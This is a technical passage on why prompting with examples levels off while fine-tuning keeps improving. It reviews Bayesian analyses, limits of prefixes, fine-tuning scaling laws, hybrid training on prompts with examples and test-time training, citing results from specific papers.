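In a small example, one coin lands heads 20% of the time and another 80%. Someone picks one of them at random and flips it repeatedly, and a predictor estimates the probability of heads on the next flip. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After three heads in a row, the odds are 64 to 1 and the predicted probability of heads is already 79%.

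A predictor with less information starts by treating every probability of heads from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its best prediction is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The table gives each predictor's typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Flips seen | Two possible coins | Any coin possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
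| 10 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | 4.0 |

With two possible coins, the squared error shrinks by more than a fifth with every flip, because the predictor only has to choose between two candidates. If the coin can have any bias, the predictor has to estimate that bias, and its squared error after n flips is 1/(6(n + 2)). Halving the typical error then takes about four times as many flips.

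Real tasks probably involve both choosing and estimating. Llama-3.3-70B's large gain on science questions from four examples seems to come from choosing, while Gemini's steady gains in translating into languages such as Oro seem to come more from estimating.

### The ideal predictor and the trained one

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a prompted model's error into two parts. In their setup, each prompt comes from one of T task types, such as linear regression, and contains k noisy examples of a particular function f of that type. Let M be the trained model's prediction for a new input x. Let M* be the average of f(x) under the posterior, which is the best prediction anyone could make from those examples. Then

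E[(f(x) − M)²] = E[(M − M*)²] + E[(f(x) − M*)²]

The term with M − M* is the Bayes gap, which measures how far the trained model falls short of the ideal predictor. The other term is the posterior variance, which measures how uncertain f(x) remains given the examples. The cross term is zero because M* is by definition the average of f(x) given the examples. The identity holds for any model, including a real language model, as long as the test tasks come from the assumed prior.

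On average, extra examples can only reduce the posterior variance. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that after k examples it is at most

V_k + 5B² × [(1 − a)/a × e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) × e^(−Ck)]

V_k is the smallest worst-case error any method could achieve with k examples if it knew the task type in advance. B is a limit on the size of the function's values, and a is the prior probability of the true type. D measures how strongly an average example favours the true type over its closest rival, and C is a similar rate that allows for misleading examples.

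The part in brackets is the extra error from not knowing the task type, and it shrinks exponentially with k. Doubling the number of types increases the number of examples needed by only a roughly fixed amount, provided the types stay equally easy to tell apart. The proof assumes that every example is, on average, evidence for the true type, so it doesn't cover types that the examples can't distinguish. When Wakayama and Suzuki trained a small transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions, about three examples were often enough for it to identify the type. After that, V_k is the larger term, and it can fall much more slowly.

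A lasting Bayes gap would make a curve stop short of the best possible accuracy, but nothing described so far would. Suppose a network predicts flips of coins of any bias, and its predictions always differ from the ideal ones by five percentage points. By the identity, its squared error after n flips is 1/(6(n + 2)) + 0.0025. The table gives the number of flips that each predictor needs.

| Target error | Ideal predictor | Network with the gap | Ratio |
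|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 6 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 8 points | 25 | 41 | 1.6 |
| 6 points | 45 | 150 | 3.3 |
| 5 points | 65 | never | – |

After only a few coin flips, the gap between the network and the ideal predictor hardly matters, because even the ideal predictor can't predict well from so little data. With more flips, the gap accounts for most of the network's error, and the network levels off while the ideal predictor keeps improving.

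Whether language models have such a gap is disputed. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that it shrinks as pretraining includes more and longer prompts, but only for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. They suggest that large language models have so much pretraining data that the posterior variance is essentially the only error left. This may not hold for unusual tasks, because their bound allows the Bayes gap to grow in proportion to how much the inputs differ from those in pretraining. A bank's private messages may well differ from the pretraining inputs.

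The format of the prompt can also prevent predictions from converging. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) points out that earlier Bayesian analyses assume one standard format, and it distinguishes formats for which predictions converge exponentially from those for which they can't converge at all. A network may also use a simpler strategy than the ideal one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a transformer's in-context behaviour as a weighted average of two learned predictors, with a prior that favours the simpler one.

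### How far small transformers fall short

Joo and Klabjan measured the gap directly, using curves whose recipe they knew. Each task works like this:

1. Draw a whole number m from 1 to 10.
2. Build a curve from a constant, m sine waves and m cosine waves, with random weights.
3. Sample points along the curve, add noise to their heights, and ask for the height at a new position.

In the experiments, small transformers with the GPT-2 design were trained for a million steps on prompts of up to 50 points and tested on prompts of up to 100. This was repeated for nine combinations of signal and noise.

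The ideal baseline, Bayesian model averaging, is given the recipe but not m or the weights. It fits the best curve for each of the ten values of m, then averages the ten predictions according to how probable each m is given the points. No method given the same information can have a lower expected error.

The transformers needed at most 10% more examples than this baseline for targets up to the 30th percentile of the performance they reached, which took 19 examples on average. They needed about 20% more at the 70th percentile and about 45% more for the most demanding targets. Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformers with simpler statistical methods that pick a single m. The transformers were the most efficient in every setting for easy targets, but from the 80th percentile upwards they missed the target in about a fifth of the settings, even with three times as many examples as the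 best method needed.

The distance between the transformers' predictions and the ideal ones stopped shrinking after a few examples, much as in the invented network above. Joo and Klabjan build a theorem on this observation. They assume that beyond some number of examples the excess risk, which plays the role of the Bayes gap, never falls below a constant Δ. For a demanding target q, the extra examples that prompting needs are then at least

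min{t : I(Y; t + 1 further examples | examples so far) > Δ}

Here Y is the answer to predict, and I is mutual information, the average amount that the further examples reveal about Y. Prompting needs enough extra examples to make up for Δ. Each further example usually reveals less than the one before, so the number needed grows as the target becomes more demanding. A second theorem shows that the bound can stay constant only if a single further example always makes up for Δ, or if further examples lose almost none of their value.

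The theorems don't establish Joo and Klabjan's conclusion that the loss of efficiency is inherent to ICL, because they assume the lasting gap instead of proving it. They also aren't specific to prompts, so a fine-tuned model that always stayed Δ away from the ideal would have the same problem.

Prompt length is another weak point. The longest training prompts had 50 points. At that length, the transformers had reached about the 60th percentile on average, where they needed between 10% and 20% more examples than the ideal. The larger losses therefore mostly come from prompts longer than any they had trained on. Joo and Klabjan tried training on 100 and 200 points, and using models with up to three times as many layers and attention heads. Both changes narrowed the gap, but it still didn't shrink as examples were added.

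It is unclear how this applies to language models, which train on much longer texts but not usually on long lists of examples. Dong and colleagues showed with artificial tables that training on such lists can remove at least part of a plateau.

The baseline is also far stronger than fine-tuning, because it is built with the knowledge that every curve consists of sine and cosine waves, which a fine-tuned network would have to learn. The 45% figure therefore doesn't measure how many more examples prompting needs than fine-tuning. If fine-tuning needed five times as many examples as the baseline, prompting would still need far fewer than fine-tuning.

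### What a prompt cannot change

A different line of theory asks what a prompt can do to a fixed network, however well someone chooses it. In a transformer's attention layers, each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Let A_ij be the weight that position i gives to position j. The layer computes it from scores s_ij:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when a prefix comes before the text. The prefix takes some share c_i of the attention, and the other weights shrink in proportion:

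A′_ij = (1 − c_i) × A_ij

If attention at one position is split 60%, 30% and 10% among three words, and an added prefix receives half of the total, the words' shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, which is still a ratio of 6:3:1. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores, and therefore the ratio.

One test of this theory used prefix-tuning, which trains lists of numbers to stand in for extra tokens at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't. A one-layer transformer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. The network had learned to attend to small digits first, and a prefix couldn't reverse that.

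Prefixes worked much better when the network had already learned the skill. After pretraining on four tasks at once, a prefix could make the network perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer network, a prefix could also combine two of the tasks, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer network, rank-1 LoRA learned that task to 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

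The proof covers only the layer that the prefix enters. By shifting that layer's output, a prefix can change the attention in later layers, though less freely than fine-tuning can. In deeper networks, training may also have failed to find a good prefix.

The limit depends on what pretraining put into the network, since specially built networks avoid it. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right trained prompt. It also constructs datasets that a given single layer cannot memorise with any prompt, however long. Petrov and colleagues later found a similar universal network. The conference abstract of their paper *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* calls trained prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning,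 but the April 2024 version replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

One of their predictions now looks too strong. They expected ICL to fail at translating into a language the model has never seen, even with many translation pairs. But going from one example to a thousand raised Gemini's translation score for Oro by 25 points, though Gemini may have seen a little of the language before.

Genewein and colleagues found a similar limit in the Bayesian account. They pretrained small networks on coins of any bias, then tried to adapt them to sequences from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin. Ideal adaptation would change a network's predictions from those in the right-hand column of the coin table to those in the middle column. Adjusting the weights could achieve this, but no prompt can, because a posterior that starts from a flat prior always has a single peak and this task needs two.

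Genewein and colleagues also discuss tasks to which pretraining gave no probability. For example, a predictor that allows only for coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads might be given a 60% coin. Before any flips it predicts 50%, which is 10 points too low. After many flips it gives almost all its probability to the 80% coin, so its prediction stays about 20 points too high however many flips follow. Fine-tuning that learned the observed share of heads would typically be within about five points after 100 flips. Prompting clearly levels off in this example while fine-tuning improves, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it's hard to say which tasks are new in this sense to a large language model.

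Counting gives another limit on prompting. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V one-token prompts but V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question, so the prompts cannot produce every assignment. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that for some sets of questions, every fixed transformer has answers that no text prompt can make it give if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the answers' length.

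Prompts made of examples are rarely shorter than the minimum length found by counting. Specifying one of 77 labels for each of the 10,003 Banking77 messages takes at least 4,200 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, but the labelled messages fill about 274,000. Yu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, very long prompts make a model give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Llama-2 still reached 88% on Banking77 with up to 1,750 examples in its prompt, so their result can't describe prompts full of relevant examples well.

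Their other results matter more for prompt optimisation. Finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. For an optimised prompt's score to be reliable, the number of examples used to choose the prompt must grow roughly in proportion to its length.

### Why few examples can adapt billions of weights

A hundred examples can't determine billions of weights, but they don't have to. Pretraining has already put the weights near values that work for many tasks, and a new task may need changes in only a few directions. Researchers test this by keeping the pretrained weights θ₀ and allowing only changes of the form

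θ = θ₀ + Pz

P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and fine-tuning adjusts only the d numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which this restricted fine-tuning comes close to the performance of full fine-tuning, with the threshold usually set at 90%.

LoRA restricts the changes differently, but results with it also suggest that few directions matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, used it on models that they had pretrained for translation and summarising. At rank 4, LoRA added about 1.9 million weights (0.19%) to a one-billion-weight model. They then tried ranks up to 128. According to their fits, this 32-fold increase removes at most 1.5% of the loss that training can still remove, and sometimes increases the loss slightly.

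A standard theorem shows why the number of directions could matter more than the number of weights. If B bits are enough to write down the change to the weights, then with probability 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on the n examples + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The size of the model doesn't appear in the guarantee, but the guarantee is weak for small n. If a task needs 200 numbers of 8 bits each, then B is 1,600, and with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the square root is 0.75. Bringing it down to 0.07 takes about 100,000 examples. The theorem shows that billions of weights needn't prevent learning from limited data, but it doesn't explain why a hundred examples are so often enough. Ordinary full fine-tuning can also move the weights in any direction, so it's a conjecture that it behaves as if it had only a few directions available.

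### A fitted law for fine-tuning data

In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch, to measure how much pretraining helps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built on that work, and fitted a formula for how the loss falls with more fine-tuning data:

L(X, D) = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

L is the loss on test data, X the number of weights in the model, and D the number of fine-tuning examples. E is the loss that would remain however large X and D became. A sets the overall scale, and α and β set how fast the loss falls as X and D grow.

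For full fine-tuning on English-to-German translation, the fitted constants are A = 120,000, α = 0.52, β = 0.15 and E = 0.75. With a billion weights, X^α is about 47,900, so the formula becomes roughly 2.5/D^0.15 + 0.75. The predicted loss falls from about 1.20 at D = 100,000 examples to about 1.00 at D = 4.5 million.

Each doubling of the data removes about 10% of the loss above E, and removing half takes about 100 times as much data. LoRA gains even less from extra data. Its β is 0.081 on the same task, so a doubling removes 5.5%, and 0.025 for English-to-Chinese, so a doubling removes 1.7%. These curves never stop falling, but on an ordinary chart they would appear to level off. In the English-to-German fit for full fine-tuning, doubling the size of the model reduces the loss as much as using about 11 times as much data.

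A power law alone doesn't distinguish fine-tuning from prompting, because the ideal coin predictor's squared error also follows one, and falls much faster, roughly as 1/n. To overtake prompting and stay ahead, fine-tuning has to approach a lower final error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't fit a final error for prompting, so their law can't show whether fine-tuning's is lower.

The law also does not cover small datasets. The fits used at least 8,000 examples for LoRA and 100,000 for full fine-tuning, and up to 20 million. As D approaches zero, the formula's loss goes to infinity, but a pretrained model has a finite loss before any fine-tuning. The formula must therefore fail somewhere at the low end, and a bank with 200 messages would be applying it there.

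*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the power law with separate constants for each subject area, which it still finds by fitting, and accounts for how much the data from other areas helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws in general as local empirical models, because the slope can change between ranges.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

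No theorem shows that a language model's prompting curve must level off before its fine-tuning curve does. Each step of the explanation has a different standing:

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| An ideal predictor identifies the type of task exponentially fast | Proved for a finite number of types that the examples can tell apart |
| A lasting Bayes gap makes demanding targets increasingly expensive | Proved, given the gap and examples of diminishing value |
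| Transformers have a lasting gap | Measured in small transformers, conjecture for language models |
| A prefix can't change relative attention in the layer it enters | Proved |
| This limit causes the plateaus in real prompting curves | Conjecture |
| Fine-tuning loss follows a power law | Fitted on translation and summarising, with 8,000 examples or more |
| Fine-tuning ends at a lower error than prompting | Proved for some artificial tasks, conjecture for language models in general |

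The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run on Joo and Klabjan's curves. An experimenter could fine-tune their transformers on the same 10 to 100 points that go into the prompts, and check whether the fine-tuned predictions keep getting closer to the ideal ones after the prompted predictions stop improving.

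## Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

Pretraining determines how a prompted model uses its examples, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no examples in the context. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on prompts that contain examples and then prompt it the same way. Bornschein and colleagues found that this hybrid matched or beat both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all their reasoning tasks. Later work shows that the choice of text in the training prompts matters a lot, because fine-tuning does little to store information in the weights when the prompt already contains it.

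### One training step

For the bank, with k = 5, the method works like this:

1. Take a labelled message, say the 40th.
2. Draw five of the 39 earlier messages at random. Write them out with their labels, followed by the 40th message and its label.
3. Compute the loss on all six labels. The words of the messages serve only as context.
4. Take a gradient step. Repeat with a fresh draw of five for the chosen number of steps, then go on to the 41st message.
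5. At test time, put five labelled messages from the training set in front of each new message.

The loss for one sequence is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_j | x₁, y₁, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j)

where j runs from 1 to k + 1. The first label has no examples before it and the last has k, so each sequence gives the model practice with every number of examples from zero to k. Step 2 draws only on earlier messages because of the prequential selection of settings described above. The method also works with examples drawn from the whole training set.

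### Earlier methods that train on other tasks

Training on lists of examples goes back at least to *MetaICL*, in which Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) drew 17 examples from one of many training tasks, trained a model to predict the answer to the last one from the other 16, and repeated this with other tasks. They then froze the weights and prompted the model with 16 examples of a task it had never trained on.

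In one setting, GPT-2 Large (770 million weights) was trained on 61 large datasets, with 819,200 examples in all, and tested on 26 small ones. Prompting without this training scored 38.2 on average. The training raised the score to 43.3, or to 49.1 in a variant that predicts the input from the label. Fine-tuning on 16 examples of the target task scored 46.4 without the earlier training and 52.0 with it. Fine-tuning on the target task therefore helped even with 16 examples, and even after training on many other tasks.

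*Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used a similar procedure but added a written instruction for each task. With five examples of a new yes-or-no task, GPT-2 Large scored 69.8, compared with 58.3 for plain prompting. A model first trained on instructions alone and then fine-tuned on the five examples scored 69.4, so putting the examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on them worked about equally well here.

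In *You Only Fine-tune Once*, He, Peng and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to prompts of up to about 1,500 examples, computing the loss on every answer. Their single model performed nearly as well as separate LoRA models trained on each target task. They estimate that a company with a thousand tasks would need about 70 hours of training instead of 1,000. The method requires a large collection of labelled data from other tasks, which is not counted in n. Bornschein and colleagues' hybrid uses only the target task's labels but needs a new training run for every task.

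### Accuracy on 23 reasoning tasks

Bornschein and colleagues tested the hybrid on Big-Bench Hard with three sizes of Gemma-2, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 tasks.

| Model | Examples | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 30 | 27.3% | 37.2% | 55.3% |
| 9B | 30 | 52.8% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| 27B | 30 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
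| 2B | about 150 | 50.7% | 37.6% | 67.5% |
| 9B | about 150 | 69.7% | 56.6% | 78.7% |
| 27B | about 150 | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning with 30 examples and lost to it with 150, as the usual view predicts. Prompting did not improve with the extra 120 examples at any model size. The hybrid scored well above both methods throughout. With 150 examples, even the 2B hybrid beat the prompted 27B model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 72.8% when prompted with 30 examples and 76.6% with 150. The 27B hybrid roughly matched it with 30 examples and beat it with 150.

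Bornschein and colleagues estimate that the hybrid reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 3 to 10. The table is consistent with this. With 30 examples, the hybrid did about as well as fine-tuning with 150 for the 9B and 27B models, a fivefold reduction, and better for the 2B model. The same ratio can't be calculated for prompting, because its accuracy levelled off below the hybrid's.

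The hybrid's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between tasks. Bornschein and colleagues report accuracy on each task averaged over the whole training run. On Web of Lies, where the model must work out whether somebody is telling the truth, the 9B model averaged 57.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 92.1% with the hybrid. On sorting words alphabetically, it averaged 49% with both methods. On multi-step arithmetic, no model averaged more than about 5% with either method, because the models had to give the answer without writing out any working.

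The hybrid also did well on 11 classification tasks with 50 to 100 examples each. With the hybrid, the 2B model scored 84.3%, compared with 77.7% for fine-tuning and 74.9% for prompting. The 27B model scored 86.4% with the hybrid, 82.6% with fine-tuning and 82.5% with prompting. In earlier work on the same tasks, Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 82.2% with prompting. But these accuracies are based on only 50 predictions per task, and the same predictions were also used to help choose the settings, so the larger models' leads of three to four points are somewhat uncertain.

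### Where the lead might come from

Each hybrid step trains the model on k + 1 answers, while a step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example trains it on one. Bornschein and colleagues acknowledge that k acts partly like a batch size. Since their ordinary fine-tuning did best at the largest number of epochs they tried, some of the hybrid's lead could come from the extra training. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning on the same k + 1 examples per step as separate inputs.

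Testing different values of k gave some evidence against this explanation. On eight of the tasks, most of the improvement came from going from no examples in the prompt to one. Going up to about five added a little, and after that accuracy levelled off or fell. If the number of answers per step were the main cause, accuracy should have risen noticeably between one example and five, since that triples the number of answers. Training with one value of k and testing with another gave no consistent pattern.

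The 9B hybrid still led when trained on ordinary batches drawn from the whole training set, so the batching method doesn't explain its lead either. With 30 examples it scored 68.9%, 16 points more than ordinary fine-tuning under the same conditions. With 150 it scored 78.7%, 11 points more.

The type of fine-tuning matters more. When Bornschein and colleagues switched the 9B model to LoRA, the hybrid's scores hardly changed, at 67.6% with 30 examples and 78.9% with 150. But LoRA improved ordinary fine-tuning with 30 examples, so the hybrid's lead at that size fell from 16 points to 8.5. The researchers conclude that LoRA makes little difference, but a developer with 30 examples should probably expect the smaller gain, because most people would use LoRA to fine-tune a model of this size on so little data.

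Ordinary fine-tuning probably also suffered because, by default, the prompts did not describe the task. A fine-tuned model with no examples in its prompt has to learn from its training data what kind of answer to give, while the hybrid's prompt includes examples that show the format. On Hyperbaton, where the model picks the sentence with the correct order of adjectives from two options, the fine-tuned 2B model averaged 1.4% and the hybrid 85.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the fine-tuned model was presumably failing to produce valid answers, which one line of instructions might have fixed.

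Bornschein and colleagues tested instructions on one task, a version of Navigate with the answers reversed. In the original task, the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In the reversed version, it has to answer "No" when they do. Prompting did very badly because the examples contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, especially the hybrid. Telling the model that the answers were reversed improved both kinds of fine-tuning further, so instructions are still useful with the hybrid.

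Gemma-2 dates from 2024, and Big-Bench Hard is a set of tasks that were hard for the models of 2022. A current model that reasons before it answers would probably solve many of them with no examples, which would leave the hybrid little to add. Tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights don't show whether this is true. Bornschein and colleagues highlight the result on Sports Understanding, where the 1.7B hybrid reached 58% with 100 examples and a prompted 30B model stayed around 47%. The task is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, so guessing gives about 50% and neither score is good. The researchers also told the Qwen3 models to answer without thinking, because they had found that thinking did not help on these tasks.

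### Parity and translation

One task in the study gives a very clear ranking of the methods. The model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, depending on how many ones have appeared so far. An answer counts as correct only if all 20 words are right. These are the results for Gemma-2 27B, with Gemini for comparison:

| Method | Examples | Strings fully correct |
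|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | about 20% |
| Prompting, Gemma-2 27B | 300 | under 2% |
| Fine-tuning, Gemma-2 27B | about 100 | 100% |
| Hybrid, Gemma-2 27B | about 30 | 100% |

The rule is simple, as the answer changes when the digit is a one and otherwise stays the same. Each string shows the rule 20 times, so 30 strings contain 600 labelled steps. The examples in the prompt therefore contained enough information, but Gemma could not apply the rule reliably even with 300 of them. It learned to do so when fine-tuning changed its weights.

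Translation had the opposite outcome. With up to about 1,000 sentence pairs, the hybrid was consistently but only marginally better than prompting at translating English into Kurdish and Bemba. Both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting at translating into English. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that the model mostly relies on translation skills from pretraining, which a thousand pairs can't improve much, and that its English may become slightly less fluent when its weights change. This fits the small gains that Lu and colleagues got by adding LoRA to long prompts.

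Parity is a single rule that the model could not yet follow, whereas a language has thousands of words and constructions, and the model learns only a few from each pair of sentences. The hybrid is likely to save the most data on tasks more like parity. Sorting bank messages falls in between, since each of the 77 categories needs its own examples but they all share a format.

### Random or similar examples in training

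Bornschein and colleagues drew the examples in each prompt at random, but a developer could instead retrieve the ones most similar to the new input. Results from an earlier hybrid suggest that the choice matters. In *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues combined one example in the prompt with prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The example improved the results only if it resembled the test input, although it always made them more stable.

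Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of training examples directly in *Contrast Matters*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil, with 50,000 sentence pairs per language. Each training prompt held up to five examples, and only the translation of the last sentence counted towards the loss. At test time, they varied how similar the examples were to the sentence being translated. They tested each model on two test sets per language, which gave 32 combinations of model, language and test set.

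Models fine-tuned on prompts with random examples learned to ignore the examples, so they translated about equally well however similar the examples in the test prompts were to the sentence being translated. When a very similar example was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples, which in turn did worse than the original models.

Models trained on prompts with similar examples did use such examples, but they were weaker when the prompt contained none. They also sometimes copied an irrelevant answer. One model was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into Tamil. It instead copied the Tamil translation of a sentence in its prompt about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, although the two sentences shared little except the word "Iraq".

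Malu and colleagues used three measures to follow these changes during training. The first compares the model's output after random examples with its output after none, to see how much it relies on its weights. The second checks whether the output follows an example that paraphrases the input. The third uses prompts with shuffled answers, to see whether the model copies one regardless of the question. When trained with random examples, the model steadily lost its ability to use a relevant one. When trained with similar examples, it relied less on its weights and copied more. The first measure is a little crude, because a model that always gave the same wrong translation would get a perfect score.

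Their remedy is to mix several kinds of training prompt:

1. Half the prompts contain random examples.
2. A quarter contain the most similar examples available.
3. A quarter contain one example chosen with a preference for similar ones, and otherwise random examples.
4. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the input, paired with the input's own correct answer, replaces one example.

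The mixture was among the best methods for translation at every level of similarity, and was the best at every level for turning questions into database queries. It did about as well as the alternatives, or better, at converting requests in three languages into a formal representation.

Some of this success comes from the paraphrases. Like the training mixture, the tests with very similar examples included paraphrases of the input paired with the correct translation, so the model had been trained on exactly that task. When Malu and colleagues left the paraphrases out of training, accuracy fell on those tests. Without paraphrases, the mixture also did no better than alternating between prompts with random examples and prompts with similar ones, so the comparison doesn't support their claim that it matters to combine both kinds within a single prompt. The evidence for varying the training prompts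 is much stronger than the evidence for this particular mixture.

Random examples may have worked so well for Bornschein and colleagues because their training runs were short. The runs took at most 2,250 gradient steps, or 15 for each of 150 examples, whereas a single pass over 50,000 sentence pairs in batches of two takes 25,000. The ability to use examples declined gradually, so a short run may leave most of it intact. With 50,000 pairs, a model can also learn the task in its weights, so it needs examples in the prompt less. A bank with 150 messages can probably use random examples safely. A bank with thousands of messages should also include similar examples in training if it plans to retrieve similar messages at test time or add new ones without retraining. Malu and colleagues did not test classification or prompts with more than five examples.

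Training on one task's prompts can also make a model worse at using examples of other tasks. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analysed this in a simplified transformer with linear attention. Adding a loss on prompts with examples improved ICL mainly on the target task and weakened it on tasks outside the training data. This matters mainly if the bank also uses the model for tasks other than sorting messages.

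### Helpful text that disappears before the test

The text in a training prompt need not be a list of examples, and it need not be there at test time. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, studied training in which some helpful text c comes before the input, but only the answer counts towards the loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | c, x)

For the bank, c could be the relevant part of a guide that defines its categories. The aim is for the model to answer correctly later without the guide. The hybrid, by contrast, keeps its examples at test time, which makes every prompt slightly longer.

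Zhu and colleagues tested this on an invented code with six alphabets of 8 or 10 characters each and five phrasebooks that link one alphabet to the next. Encoding a string takes five rounds, one per phrasebook. Each round shifts the string by one character, splits it into pairs, and replaces each pair with another according to the phrasebook. With ten characters per alphabet, there are 100 rules per phrasebook, or 500 in all. Each character of the result depends on ten characters of the original. The model receives only the original string and the final one.

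They first taught Llama 3.2 3B to use phrasebooks in general by training it on many such codes with random phrasebooks. Then they fixed one set of phrasebooks and trained the model on 10,000 to a million strings in that code. In the most successful version, the prompt at first contained all the rules needed for the string, plus some unneeded ones. The share of rules missing from the prompt then rose from none to all over the first 60% of training.

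This took about a tenth as many strings as ordinary fine-tuning to reach the same accuracy without phrasebooks. Leaving out a random 20% of the rules throughout training also worked well, and the model could then encode new strings perfectly with no rules in its prompt. The model failed to learn the code if the prompts always contained every rule, if the rules were wrong, or if it had not first learned how to use phrasebooks.

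Complete prompts failed for the same reason as Park and colleagues' training texts that put the news item before the question. The model could find the answer in the text, so it could predict it without changing its weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the model stored only rules whose absence had raised its loss.

The tenfold saving counts only the strings. It leaves out the 500 rules in the phrasebooks, which specify the code completely, and the training that taught the model to use phrasebooks. A developer can save labels this way only if somebody already knows the rules and can write them down.

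### Why the saving can be exponential

Zhu and colleagues also proved a result about how the amount of training grows with the number of phrasebooks d. They found that Llama used earlier phrasebooks in earlier layers, and so they analysed a simplified model with one layer per phrasebook:

V_{i+1} = HardMax(C_i + W_i) × Shift(V_i)

V_i is the string before round i, and Shift moves it by one character. C_i contains the rules of phrasebook i in the prompt, and W_i contains those stored in the weights. For each pair of characters, HardMax picks the translation with the highest total.

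Without rules in the prompt, the model has to learn all the phrasebooks at once. Correcting one rule barely improves the final string while the others are still wrong, so the training signal is very weak. Zhu and colleagues prove that for alphabets of n characters, gradient descent and similar methods then need an amount of training that grows exponentially with d, at least as fast as n^(cd) for some positive constant c.

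With the phrasebooks in the prompt, the model can learn one rule at a time:

1. Remove a single rule from the prompt. Everything else is still there, so any error must come from the missing rule.
2. Try the n² possible translations for that pair of characters, and find the one that gives correct results.
3. Store it in W_i, and remove the next rule.

The total training this takes grows no faster than n⁶ d log d, which is polynomial. Going from five phrasebooks to ten with the same alphabets multiplies this bound by a little under three. If c were 1 and each alphabet had ten characters, the same increase would multiply the bound for training without phrasebooks by 100,000.

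Language models are trained by gradient descent, not by the search in step 2. Zhu and colleagues have a proof for gradient descent only with two phrasebooks. For more than two, they offer a conjecture, which simulations of the simplified model with ten phrasebooks support. In those simulations, the gradient usually pointed to the correct translation when one rule was missing, but less reliably when more were missing.

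The proof also measures data by the total length of all training strings, counting a string again each time the model sees it, rather than by n. A few dozen strings could in principle contain enough information to work out five phrasebooks of 100 rules each, so the code is hard to learn because the rules are hard to find, and more labels are only one way to make finding them easier. A bank's categories don't build on each other the way the phrasebooks do. A model can learn one label without knowing the other 76, so a written guide might reduce the number of labels the bank needs, but there is no reason to expect an exponential reduction.

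## Adapting parameters at test time from the examples in the prompt

Bornschein and colleagues mostly tested their hybrid with 30 to 150 labelled examples and trained the model once per task. Some tasks come with only three or four examples and a single question. Test-time training handles these by updating the model's weights when the question arrives. It trains only on the examples that would have gone into the prompt anyway, and discards the update when the task is finished.

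### Practice problems from three examples

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested the method on Big-Bench Hard and on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that coloured blocks fall to the bottom.

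Suppose a puzzle has three solved pairs, A, B and C. The method works like this:

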